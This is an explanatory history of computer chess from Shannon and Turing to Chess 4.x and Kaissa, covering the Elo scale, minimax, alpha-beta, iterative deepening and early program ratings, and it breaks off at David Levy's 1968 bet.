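# Computer chess from the first programs to superhuman engines: how long the climb took and why

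## How chess strength is measured and how a program picks a move

The modern history of computer chess begins around 1950, when mathematicians and engineers first worked out how a general-purpose computer could choose a move. The programs of the 1950s played at about the level of a beginner. In 1997 Deep Blue, a machine IBM built to play chess, won a match against the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, and by about 2006 the best programs were clearly stronger than every human. The part of a chess program that chooses the moves, as distinct from the part that displays the board, is usually called the "engine".

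That climb is easier to follow if you know the rating scale that chess players use to compare their strength and how nearly all of these programs pick a move.

### The Elo scale

In 1960 the United States Chess Federation adopted a rating system by Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess organiser, and FIDE, the world chess federation, took it up in 1970. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes a scale on which a difference between two ratings converts into an expected score, and a score converts back into a difference. A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

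expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a rating gap of 200, the exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76% of the points. For a gap of 700, the exponent is −1.75, the power is about 0.018, and the expected score is about 98%. A draw counts as half a point, so a player who wins 60 games out of 100, draws 32 and loses 8 has scored 76%.

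Each 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten anywhere on the scale, so a rise from 1000 to 1200 shifts the odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor as a rise from 2600 to 2800. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, since the numbers themselves are arbitrary, as Elo pointed out. Chess organisers were already using four-digit ratings and a reference point of 2000, and Elo kept both because players were used to them.

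The formula only approximates how people really score. Elo used the normal curve, and US Chess later switched to the slightly different curve given above, as Regan recounts in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. FIDE's regulations (2023) still use a printed table, which agrees with the formula at 200 points (0.76) but differs at 700, where it gives 0.99. Regan also notes that players with a 200-point advantage score a little under 75% in practice, because the ratings on both sides are uncertain.

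After an event, a player's new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings react. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most others and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. A player with K = 20 who meets five equally rated opponents is expected to score 2.5, so a score of 4 adds 30 points. The same formula works for a program if it plays people whose ratings are reliable. Games between engines alone determine only the differences between their ratings, so a rating list based on such games needs some outside link to human ratings.

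### The human range

The table gives the human landmarks.

| Rating | Level |
|---|---|
| about 800 | beginner |
| about 1500 | average tournament player |
| 2200 | master |
| 2400 | international master |
| 2500 | grandmaster |
| 2851 | Kasparov's peak |
| 2882 | highest human rating recorded |

Magnus Carlsen reached the last figure in May 2014, and it is still the record in Guinness World Records' *Highest chess rating (men)*. In December 2026 he led the world with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

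A beginner rated 800 is 2,082 points below Carlsen's peak of 2882. That gap is a little more than ten steps of 200 points, and a player at the top of any step should score about three points out of four against a player at the bottom of it. The formula predicts that the beginner would score one point in roughly 160,000 games against Carlsen at his peak, though nobody could test that. Even a player who has just reached 2500 should expect only about one point in ten games against a player rated 2882.

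The bottom of the human range is much less certain than the top. The figure of 800 comes from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a short study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the pace of AI progress. The study took the figure from a Wikipedia article. Official figures also vary. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) sets the lowest possible US rating at 100 and starts an adult newcomer with no other rating at 1300, while FIDE publishes no ratings below 1400. Choosing 600 or 1000 for a beginner would also be reasonable, and would slightly change the date when machines entered the human range.

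US and FIDE ratings also differ somewhat. Under Glickman and Doan's conversion, a FIDE rating of 2500 corresponds to about 2570 in the United States, and a FIDE rating of 1500 to about 1277. The two scales cross near 1900. Both scales also change over time. US Chess (2024) reports that in March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by two fifths of its distance from 2000, so a 1500 player became a 1700 player. These differences matter here because some of the best-known machine ratings of the 1980s were US ratings. A 70-point discrepancy is small compared with a climb of two thousand points, but it can change the year in which a machine is said to have reached grandmaster level.

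### Looking ahead and scoring the result

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gave the standard account of how a computer could play. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reasoned that because chess has no hidden information and no dice, a machine could in principle follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to the perfect move. But he put the number of lines from the starting position at about 10^120, too many for any computer to follow. A program therefore has to stop partway through each line and estimate how good the position is.

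The lines of play form a tree. Each position is a node, and each legal move is a branch to a new node. One move by one side is a ply, so a white move and the black reply make two plies. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) credits the term "ply" to Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning. Programmers state the depth of a search in plies and its speed in nodes per second.

At the chosen depth the program applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without looking any further ahead. Shannon's sample function counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (pawns that are hard to defend), adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the opponent's total from one's own. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn. White is ahead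 by 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. If better-placed pieces give Black ten more legal moves than White, the function scores the position as level. Shannon offered these weights as rough guesses, and programmers have been adjusting such weights ever since.

Such a rule can badly misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the count puts White a queen ahead. Shannon therefore wanted to apply the function only to quiet positions, and programs commonly follow captures past the nominal depth until the position is quiet. Programs can still overlook a loss that can be delayed. Marsland describes a position in which Black's queen is doomed, but Black can put off the loss by giving up one pawn after another. A program searching eight plies may sacrifice four pawns and score the queen as safe, because the capture now lies beyond the depth of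 the search.

### Minimax

Minimax uses the scores at the bottom of the tree to choose a move at the top. It picks the move with the best result, assuming the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program. A program that simply headed for the position with the highest score might never reach it, because the opponent can steer the game elsewhere.

Shannon's example gives White three moves and Black three replies to each. In the table below, positive scores favour White. The worst score for White in each row (+1, −7 and −6) is Shannon's, and the other six are arbitrary.

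| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worst for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +8 | −7 | −7 |
| C | +6 | −6 | +2 | −6 |

The highest score, +8, is under B, but Black would answer B with the third reply, leaving White at −7. Move A guarantees White at least +1, so White plays A. In a deeper tree, the program alternates the same two operations all the way up, taking the minimum score wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is.

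### Alpha-beta

Minimax as described evaluates all nine final positions, but the program can choose the same move after evaluating only six. Suppose it has calculated that move A is worth +1. It then turns to move B, where the first reply scores −2. Black can hold White to −2 or less after B, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. B's true value is −7, but the program doesn't need to calculate it. Under move C, the first reply scores +6, which doesn't rule C out, but the second scores −6, which does, so the program skips the third.

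This method is called alpha-beta, after the two bounds (the score each side can already be sure of) that the program carries through the tree. Marsland traces the idea of pruning a minimax search to a 1958 paper by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon and, citing Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, further back to John McCarthy's group at MIT. Alpha-beta always returns the minimax answer for the given depth and evaluation function, so it doesn't risk missing a good move as a rule of thumb for discarding unpromising moves would.

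How much it saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. Had it taken the same table in the order C, B, A, it would have visited all nine positions and saved nothing. Had it begun with A and met Black's strongest reply first under both B and C, five would have been enough. Knuth and Moore proved that with W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, the smallest possible number of final positions is

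W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean D/2 rounded up and rounded down. For W = 3 and D = 2 this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the example. Chess positions offer about 35 legal moves on average, and at that width the saving becomes enormous.

| Depth in plies | Final positions, plain minimax | Final positions, alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
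| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 |

With perfect ordering, alpha-beta reduces the positions searched at four plies from about 1.5 million to about 2,450. The table also shows that searching eight plies with perfect ordering takes only twice as many positions as searching four plies without alpha-beta. Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves beforehand, which is what the search is meant to find, but good guesses help a great deal. Programs try captures early, because a capture often refutes a bad move, and they try moves that have just produced a cutoff in a neighbouring position. Regan judges that the best case is often achievable.

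### The price of one more ply

Alpha-beta reduces the number of positions a program must search, but that number still grows exponentially with depth. In plain minimax, each additional ply multiplies the work by 35. In the best case for alpha-beta, two additional plies multiply it by about 35, so each one multiplies it by the square root of 35, or roughly 6, on average. If b is the multiplier per ply and N is the number of positions a machine can examine in the time allowed for a move, the machine reaches a depth of about log N / log b, so depth grows with the logarithm of speed.

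At a multiplier of 6, a computer that is twice as fast searches about 0.4 of a ply deeper. A thousandfold gain in speed adds just under four plies, and a millionfold gain just under eight. If the speed of computers doubles every two years, a program that never changes gains one ply in about five years. Exponential growth in computer speed therefore produces slow, roughly linear growth in search depth. Programmers can do better by finding further methods that lower the multiplier, or by writing an evaluation function that makes the program play better at the same depth. This arithmetic does not show how many rating points an extra ply adds, so programmers had to measure that by experiment.

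AI Impacts dates chess programs' entry into the range of human playing strength to 1957 at the latest, with a program rated about 800. It has them passing the top of that range 49 years later, in 2006, when the engine Rybka was rated 2902 on a Swedish list. The starting figure is weak because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec for which AI Impacts could find no source, and the end date depends on how well the Swedish list matches human ratings. Even if both dates are off by several years, the climb took decades. Yet Shannon had published the evaluation function and minimax by 1950, and pruning was in print by 1958. Since so much of the method was available at the start, the questions are why the climb took about half a century and how much of it was due to faster hardware.

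## The first programs and how weakly they played, 1948 to 1966

### Shannon's two strategies

By 1950 Shannon had worked out that a plain minimax program would play badly even on a very fast computer. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possible lines, and 40 such pairs of moves give 10^120. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position was equally impractical, since he estimated that there were around 10^43.

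A search that stops after three moves by each side still has about a billion positions to evaluate. Even at one per microsecond, which Shannon thought very optimistic, that takes more than 16 minutes a move. He called a program that considers every legal move to a fixed depth "type A" (full-width search). It would be weak as well as slow, because it spends most of its time on pointless moves and stops at its depth limit even if a player is in check or halfway through an exchange.

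His remedy was type B, or selective search. One function tests whether a position is quiet, and the program follows each line until it reaches a quiet position, going at least two moves deep and at most about ten. A second function scores each move to decide whether to examine it. Checks, captures and attacks score high, and the score a move needs rises as the line gets longer. Shannon drew on experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud. In one, a master considered 16 lines and only 44 positions before choosing a move. But Shannon warned that strong moves often look bad at first, for instance because they put a piece where the opponent can take it, and that the program must not discard them.

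He also wanted a fuller evaluation function, with further terms for features such as passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), rooks on open files, pinned pieces and attacks on the squares around the king. He left the weights to be determined by experiment.

Most early programmers chose type B. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Claude Shannon* attributes this to de Groot's influence and to nobody yet appreciating alpha-beta. Without alpha-beta, discarding moves by rule of thumb looked like the only way to search to a useful depth.

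### Turochamp, a program run by hand

The British mathematician Alan Turing and his friend David Champernowne had written the rules for a chess program, Turochamp, in 1948, before Shannon's paper appeared. No computer could run it, so Turing worked out its moves with pencil and paper. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes a search of three plies that continued along captures until no further capture was possible. A pawn counted 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. Each piece other than a pawn also earned the square root of the number of moves it could make, and defended pieces, castling and advanced pawns earned smaller credits. To measure how exposed the king was, Turing imagined a queen on its square and deducted the square root of the number of moves that queen would have.

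These rules gave odd results from the first move. Pushing the king's pawn two squares earns 0.4 for the advance but loses √2, or about 1.4, because the imaginary queen then has two squares to go to. Pushing it one square earns 0.2 and loses √1, or 1, so the shorter push scores about 0.2 higher. Turing played the two-square push anyway, probably because any chess player would, and didn't calculate the alternative.

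Turochamp beat Champernowne's wife, who was a beginner. In 1952 it lost to Turing's colleague Alick Glennie in 29 moves, after taking a pawn with its queen and allowing Glennie to pin the queen against the king. Only the second game survives, and it is poor evidence of how well the rules played. When programmers at the software company ChessBase coded the rules in 2004, their version departed from Turing's recorded moves in ten places. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own version and got most of the same departures. Donald Michie, a wartime colleague of Turing's, suggested to ChessBase's Frederic Friedel that the errors were Turing's, since Turing hadn't cared about details. The ChessBase version also moves a rook instead of making the fatal queen capture, so the game's most famous blunder was probably Turing's mistake in applying the rules.

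The reconstruction takes less than five milliseconds to do a calculation that took Turing at least a quarter of an hour. Kasparov, who played against it in 2012, guessed that at five seconds a move it could beat most amateurs. If he was right, much of Turochamp's weakness came from a lack of computing speed.

### Los Alamos chess

According to the Computer History Museum's *First Tests*, the first chess program to run on a computer could find the best move only when checkmate was two moves away. Dietrich Prinz wrote it in England in 1951. Five years later, a group at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, including Paul Stein and Stanislaw Ulam, had a computer playing whole games of a reduced form of chess, on a 6×6 board without bishops.

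Their computer, MANIAC I, carried out about ten thousand instructions a second and had roughly 5,000 bytes of fast memory, according to *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved*, a mathematical analysis of one of the program's games. The program was type A, so it tried every legal move to a depth of four plies, and it took about 12 minutes a move. Los Alamos chess has around 22 legal moves in a position, against 35 in the full game, so four plies lead to about 234,000 final positions instead of 1.5 million. The group estimated that each move in the full game would have taken two hours, and the machine broke down about every five hours.

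The evaluation function had two terms, material and mobility. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023), one pawn was worth eight legal moves, whereas Shannon had guessed ten. The group tested the program in three games. In the first, MANIAC played both sides, and the programmers used the result to adjust the weight on mobility. In the second, it lost to Martin Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and strong player, who could predict its moves. It won the third in 23 moves against a laboratory assistant who had learned chess during the previous week.

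Kruskal beat MANIAC despite starting without a queen. The later analysis proved that after his first move, MANIAC, playing Black, could have forced checkmate within 21 moves whatever White did. MANIAC couldn't look far enough ahead to find the win, and it lost in 38 moves.

### Bernstein's seven moves

Alex Bernstein, a programmer and experienced chess player at IBM, led the team that wrote the first program to play the complete game of chess, around 1957. The program ran on an IBM 704 and was type B, searching only the seven most plausible moves at each position. It searched four plies deep in about eight minutes. The Chessprogramming wiki lists its evaluation terms as material, mobility, control of squares and the defence of the king.

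Seven moves at each of four plies make 7^4 = 2,401 lines. Adding the positions along the way gives 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800, the same number per move as in the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for the 1958 film *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704*. The machine was therefore examining about six positions a second. A plain minimax search of all 35 moves to the same depth would have taken three days.

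Alpha-beta was another way to reduce the search. With perfect move ordering, a full-width search to four plies needs 2,449 final positions, almost the same as Bernstein's 2,401, and it misses nothing within that depth. John McCarthy recalled that he recommended the method to Bernstein while the program was still being developed, but could not convince him. Bernstein's choice was still reasonable at the time, because nobody can order moves perfectly, and if imperfect ordering had made the search ten times larger, each move would have taken over an hour.

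Because it searched only selected moves, the program could miss short tactics, such as the checkmate known as Philidor's Legacy. Black's king is in the corner behind its own pawns, with a rook nearby. White puts the queen right next to the king, on a square that White's knight protects. The king can't take the queen, so the rook has to, and the rook now blocks the king's last way out. The knight moves and gives checkmate. The sequence takes three plies, so any full-width search of four plies finds it. A search limited to seven moves per position finds it only if the queen move is among the seven, and a rule that marks down moves that give away a queen would rank that move near the bottom. The same limit applied to the opponent's replies, so a program of this type could also overlook the combination when its opponent threatened it.

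Even a good selection rule fails often over a whole game. If it keeps the best move nine times out of ten, it keeps every move in a line of four best moves with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%. Over 40 moves, the chance that the program never discards its own best move is about 1.5%.

Reports differ on how well Bernstein's program played. Bernstein, quoted in *The history of computer chess part 4 Alex Bernstein continued*, called it "a sort of respectable beginner's game" with an occasional remarkably good move. A course timeline from UC Irvine, *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), rates it a "passable amateur", while the Computer History Museum reports that novices could beat it. History of Information records that it defeated an inexperienced opponent. Beginners vary in skill, so all of these could be roughly true, though "passable amateur" seems generous.

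### Newell, Shaw and Simon

In 1958, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation finished a program that was much more selective about which moves it examined. It ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer. The three wanted to learn how people think, so they cared less about how well a program played than about whether it searched as a person does.

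In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, Newell and Simon (1964) list the parts programmers had used to build such searches. Each of several routines proposes moves for a single purpose, such as adding a defender to an attacked piece. Another rule sets how many of these proposals to examine. A program may also stop at the first move whose value passes a preset level, without checking for a better one. The search tree they printed from one of their own programs starts with only five options for Black, one of which is to make no move.

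They estimated that the programs examined from about 50 to 800,000 positions per move. According to their reading of de Groot, a human player considers no more than about a hundred in a quarter of an hour. Their own program was close to the human number, but they wrote that the whole field had reached only "chess of modest caliber".

Their one striking success was a program Simon had worked on that looked only for forced checkmates. It found a combination eight moves deep after examining 52 branches. Its main rule was to try first the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. This kept the search tree narrow, but it depends on nearly every move being a threat the opponent must answer, and most chess positions don't offer such a series of threats.

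### Kotok-McCarthy and the Moscow match

Between 1959 and 1962 Alan Kotok and four fellow students at MIT, working under McCarthy, wrote a program that combined the two ways of cutting the search. It gave every legal move a quick score, kept the plausible ones, and ran alpha-beta on them. On an IBM 7090 it examined 1,100 positions a minute, according to UC Irvine's timeline, about three times Bernstein's rate. A move took five to twenty minutes.

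By 1962 Kotok's program had played only parts of four games, and he judged it comparable to an amateur with about 100 games of experience. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* says that it could beat amateurs. In their 1964 survey, Newell and Simon called it probably the best program so far and reported that it had sometimes done well against quite good players who started without a queen.

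In late 1966 it began a four-game match against a program from the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) in Moscow. The two sides exchanged moves by telegraph for nine months. ITEP's type A program won 3–1, although its M-2 computer was slower than the American machine, as the Chessprogramming wiki notes.

The type A program's win doesn't show that type A was the better of Shannon's two strategies. By the Elo formula, a 75% score corresponds to a lead of about 190 points. But if two equal programs played four games without draws, one of them would score at least three points 62.5% of the time, so the result doesn't establish a lead of any size. The teams also worked under unequal conditions. The students had left MIT and their program was several years out of date, while the Moscow group had advice from the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik. The match did show that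 a program could search every legal move on a slow machine and hold its own against the best selective program of a few years earlier.

### When did machines enter the human range?

Two charts rate this early play. Moravec's gives 800 for 1957, and one by L. Stephen Coles in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts found no source for either rating.

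Coles's point can't be a measurement, because no computer had played a game of chess by 1950. Shannon had a design on paper, Turing was calculating by hand, and Prinz's program for solving two-move problems was a year away.

Moravec's figure is more believable. AI Impacts takes it to refer to Bernstein's program, and a rating of 800 fits a program that could beat an inexperienced player and lose to a novice, but 600 or 1000 would fit too. Against an average tournament player rated 1500, a program rated 600 should score about half a point in 100 games, one rated 800 about two points, and one rated 1000 about five. Telling these ratings apart would have taken many games. At eight minutes a move, Bernstein's program needed over five hours of computer time to make its moves in a 40-move game, so 100 games would have occupied an IBM 704 continuously for more than three weeks. Beginners would have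 made better test opponents, but they had no reliable ratings to compare with.

The date when machines entered the human range of playing strength depends on what counts as evidence. If a win over an inexperienced player is enough, the date is 1957, or 1956 if the reduced Los Alamos game counts. Kotok's program makes 1962 a safer date. If only ratings earned against people in tournaments count, the date is 1967, when the MIT program Mac Hack earned a rating already well above 800.

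Whichever of these dates is right, programs took at most ten years to go from playing complete games to playing like a human beginner. AI Impacts suggests that it took no time at all, but admits that its sources are weak. A short interval is unsurprising. Shannon tried playing against random legal moves and usually gave checkmate in four or five moves, so a program that only follows the rules plays far worse than any human. Counting the pieces and looking a move or two ahead prevents the worst of those moves, and every program described here did both from the start.

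### The ten-year forecast

In a 1958 paper on operations research, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. (The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* dates the forecast to 1957.) Ten years later, the best programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, a web page that tracks AI predictions. Stein and Ulam were more accurate, writing in 1957 that master-level play was at least 20 years away. Programs reached that level in the early 1980s.

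Selective search went wrong partly because it depends on recognising which few moves to look at, and nobody knew how to program that recognition. Newell and Simon's 1964 paper described de Groot's comparison of strong and weak players, which found almost no difference in how many positions they examined. But when he showed them a position for a few seconds and asked them to reproduce it, grandmasters did so perfectly and weaker players did much worse. Newell and Simon conceded that work on chess programs had revealed little about the broader concepts players use, such as a weak king's side or control of the centre. Shannon had described the difficulty in 1950, writing that a person can learn a general idea from one or two examples, while a computer needs every condition and exception spelled out.

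Faster computers couldn't make up for this within ten years. If speed doubled every two years, a program would run 32 times faster in 1968 than in 1958. If each extra ply took six times as much computation, a program that searched four plies in 1958 would search about six in 1968. Few people were working on the problem anyway. Newell and Simon recalled that after a handful of programs between 1957 and 1959, there was little activity in the field for several years.

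## The first rated programs and the return to searching every move, 1967 to 1979

### Mac Hack VI

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT and a good chess player, came across a printout of the Kotok program's analysis while visiting Stanford during the match with Moscow. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he remembered being horrified by the play. As he recalled it, the program searched the four most plausible moves at the first ply and fewer and fewer after that, down to one. Greenblatt thought this hopeless. A quick guess at the best move is often wrong, and a program that examines only one move has no alternatives to compare it with.

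Greenblatt began writing Mac Hack VI in mid-November 1966 and had it playing within weeks (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, 1967, *The Greenblatt Chess Program*). It ran on a PDP-6, which carried out roughly 100,000 instructions a second. It was still a type B program, but it searched much more widely than earlier ones. In tournaments it examined 15 moves at each of the first two plies, 9 at each of the next two and 7 at the fifth, plus captures. Excluding captures, that is 127,575 lines, against about 52.5 million for a search of every move to the same depth, assuming 35 moves per position. With alpha-beta pruning at its most effective, the figures fall to 1,079 and 44,099.

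To pick the moves, the program kept tables of which pieces attacked which squares, which pieces were pinned and who would come out ahead in an exchange on a given square. Greenblatt put in about fifty rules of thumb, by the Computer History Museum's count. The program followed captures at the end of each line, and it also looked further if two pieces were under attack at once, since a player can often save only one. Larry Kaufman, a student and chess master, supplied 8,000 to 10,000 opening moves for it to play from memory. Whenever the program played a bad move, Greenblatt's group tried to find the cause and fix it. He thought this debugging mattered more than anything else, because one blunder loses a game.

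### Remembering positions

Mac Hack also kept a table of positions it had already evaluated, which Marsland's *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990) lists among its advances. Programmers call this a transposition table, because chess players say that a game "transposes" when a different order of moves leads to the same position. If White and Black each play two moves, and none of them interferes with another, four orders lead to the same position. With three moves each, 36 orders do. A program without such a table searches the position again each time it reaches it by another order.

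With a table, the program works as follows:

1. It converts the position into a number, which picks out a slot in the table.
2. After searching the position, it stores the score there, with the depth of the search and the best move it found.
3. When it meets the position again, it looks in the slot. If the stored search went at least as deep as it now needs, it uses the stored score and skips the search.

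Alpha-beta often establishes only that a score is no higher or no lower than some value, so each entry must also record whether its score is exact or just a limit.

The Chessprogramming wiki gives the size of Mac Hack's table as 32K, but the program can't have had a table that large in its first two tournaments. CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, an account on an anthropology blog, says that the PDP-6 then had only 16K of memory and that the program used nearly all of it. The laboratory later installed a 256K memory.

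### The first tournaments and the Dreyfus game

On 21 January 1967, members of the laboratory took a teletype by taxi to a Boston chess club and connected it to the PDP-6 by telephone. Mac Hack lost its first game, in 55 moves, to Carl Wagner, a master rated 2163. It lost three other games and drew one, for a score of ½–4½. The tournament director, Benjamin Landey, called it a beginner that could find "a couple of pretty combinations" but was very weak in the endgame. Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017) reprints the report from the magazine Chess Life. Greenblatt later remembered the draw as being against Landey, but the magazine names the opponent as Conroy, rated 1365. In its second tournament, the program beat Landey and lost its other four games.

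Mac Hack VI also beat Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher and well-known critic of artificial intelligence. According to CASTAC, Dreyfus had said that a computer couldn't beat even a child. Gerald Sussman, a member of the laboratory, invited him to play, and he lost in 37 moves, according to the game database entry *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. The game answered his claim, but it is poor evidence of the program's strength because Greenblatt didn't think much of Dreyfus as a player.

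### Sorting out Mac Hack's ratings

Histories give Mac Hack's rating as anything from 1239 to 1820, partly because they mix two kinds of rating. The US Chess Federation carried its ratings over from one event to the next and marked them as provisional when they were based on only 10 to 24 games. A performance rating is the rating that would have predicted a player's score in a single event. For a player scoring near 50% over five games, half a point more or less changes the performance rating by about 70 points.

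*HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988), an article about a later chess machine, gives another figure for Mac Hack.

| Figure | Date | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1239 | February 1967 | Chess Life | official, provisional, after five games |
| 1243 | 1967 | later histories | probably the same rating, slightly altered |
| 1338 | June 1967 | federation list | official, provisional |
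| 1493 | later in 1967 | federation list | official, provisional |
| about 1400 | for 1967 | Computer History Museum | retrospective, rounded |
| about 1440 | for 1966–67 | Berliner | retrospective |
| 1640 | 1967 | later histories | probably a performance rating |
| about 1820 | 1967 | Greenblatt's recollection | best performance in one tournament |

The 1640 figure is well above every rating the federation printed that year, so it most likely describes one good result. The best figure for the end of 1967 is 1493, roughly the level of an average tournament player. Some of the rise from 1239 came from Greenblatt's repairs, and some came from the rating moving closer to the program's actual strength, because the first rating was based on only five games.

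### Northwestern University changes its mind

Greenblatt had other work and soon spent little time on chess. The leading program of the 1970s was called Chess, followed by a version number. Larry Atkin, Keith Gorlen and David Slate had started it in 1968 as graduate students at Northwestern University, near Chicago. It won eight of the ten North American computer chess championships from 1970 to 1979.

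Greenblatt refused to enter such events. He thought programs had so many faults that a game between two of them was close to random, and he preferred to test his against people. David Levy, a Scottish chess champion who helped run the championships, thought the events were the main reason programs improved, because the programmers chatted during the games and went home with each other's ideas. Both could be right, since programmers could learn from each other even if the results were a poor measure of their programs.

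Up to version 3.6, Chess was a selective program. For version 4.0, in 1973, Slate and Atkin rewrote it to search every legal move to a fixed depth, the approach Shannon had called type A. Two techniques let it do this with much less computation than programs had needed in the 1950s.

### Iterative deepening

Alpha-beta needs a good guess at the best move, and iterative deepening gets one from a shallower search:

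1. The program searches every move one ply deep and notes which is best.
2. It starts again and searches two plies deep, trying that move first.
3. It searches three plies deep, beginning with the best line from the second search, and continues in this way, one ply deeper each time.
4. When time runs out, it plays the best move from the last search it finished.

The program repeats all its earlier work each time, but the earlier searches are small. In the best case for alpha-beta, with 35 moves in each position, searches of one, two, three and four plies reach a total of 3,812 final positions, while the five-ply search reaches 44,099, so the repetition adds about 9%. It adds about 56% to a six-ply search, because the best-case number of positions grows in uneven steps. Even that addition is small compared with the 1.8 billion final positions that a six-ply search would reach with the moves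 in the worst order.

The transposition table makes the method work throughout the tree. After a four-ply search, the table holds a best move for many of the positions that the five-ply search will visit. The stored scores come from searches one ply too shallow, so the program can't reuse them, but it can try the stored moves first. If a stored move is still good, it produces a cutoff and the program skips the other moves in that position.

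Iterative deepening also helped programs manage their time. Tournament rules typically allowed two hours for 40 moves, or three minutes a move, and a program that searched to a fixed depth could easily take too long in a crowded position. A program that deepens step by step always has a move ready, and it automatically searches deeper in endgames, where there are fewer legal moves.

### Why searching everything won

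Selective search still examined fewer positions to reach the same depth. At five plies, Mac Hack's limits on how many moves it considered at each ply let it examine about one-fortieth as many positions as a full-width search, if both ordered their moves perfectly. Since each extra ply multiplies the work by six, that saving is worth about two extra plies.

The selective program, by contrast, had to spend time at every position deciding which moves to keep. Like Bernstein's program, it could also discard the right move. Marsland describes another program, Blitz, that began as a selective searcher, dropping moves in every position. He writes that the time saved often "was not worth the attendant risks", and its programmers also switched to searching every move when a faster computer became available.

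A full-width search misses no tactical trick within its depth, which matters because, as Greenblatt stressed, losing a single pawn can decide a game. A faster computer also reliably lets a full-width program search deeper, whereas a selective program still discards the same good moves unless someone widens its search.

### The Cyber 176 and the rise to 1900

Full-width search didn't raise ratings much at first. Berliner puts early versions of Chess 4 at about 1600, only some 100 points above Mac Hack's last rating in 1967. He says the rating rose dramatically, to around 1900, when version 4.6 moved to the Control Data Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers then in production.

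Results against people fit a rise at about that time. In 1976 Chess 4.5, on another large Cyber machine, won all five of its games in the under-1800 section of a California tournament, against opponents rated from 1693 to 1784. Reports give its performance rating as 1950, but a perfect score sets no upper limit, so that figure depends on the convention used to calculate it. The Chessprogramming wiki also records a 5–0 win in an open tournament in Minnesota, and a win over the grandmaster Walter Browne while he was playing many opponents at once. By 1978 version 4.7 had a much firmer rating of 2030, based on 31 tournament games, and observers put version 4.9 at about 2100 a year later.

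It is unclear how much of the gain came from faster computers. The only direct comparison came in 1975, when Levy played twelve games at once against programs. Chess 4.4 played two of them, one on the university's older CDC 6400 and one on a faster Cyber 175. Newborn, who organised the championships, reports that the program drew the game on the Cyber and lost the other. One game on each machine is very weak evidence. Slate and Atkin were also improving the program between versions 4.0 and 4.6, and nobody tested the old version on the new computer in rated play.

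Still, the timing suggests that hardware accounted for most of the 300-point gain from 1600 to 1900. The program had used full-width search for about three years by then without becoming much stronger than Mac Hack. The software contributed a method that could use extra speed to search deeper, and experiments at the end of the decade began to measure how much strength each extra ply added.

### Kaissa

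Kaissa, a program from Moscow, won the first World Computer Chess Championship, in Stockholm in 1974, ahead of Northwestern's Chess 4.0. It was written by members of the group whose type A program had beaten Kotok's. Kaissa won all its games, including one against Chaos, which had beaten Chess 4.0, and drew an exhibition game with Chess 4.0 afterwards. Kaissa was running on a computer in Moscow, and some organisers worried that a grandmaster might be helping it, so Levy arranged for an employee of ICL, the British company that had made the computer, to sit in the machine room during play.

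Chess 4.6 won the second championship, in Toronto in 1977, and then beat Kaissa in an exhibition game. Sports Illustrated's *Lets go big beige machine* (1977) reported from the event that the best programs were still "no match for masters".

### Levy's bet

John McCarthy lost a game of chess to Levy in August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh during a workshop on machine intelligence, and told him a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy had easily beaten Kotok's program a few weeks before and thought this was nonsense. He recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary of £895. McCarthy called over to Donald Michie, their host, who took half the bet.

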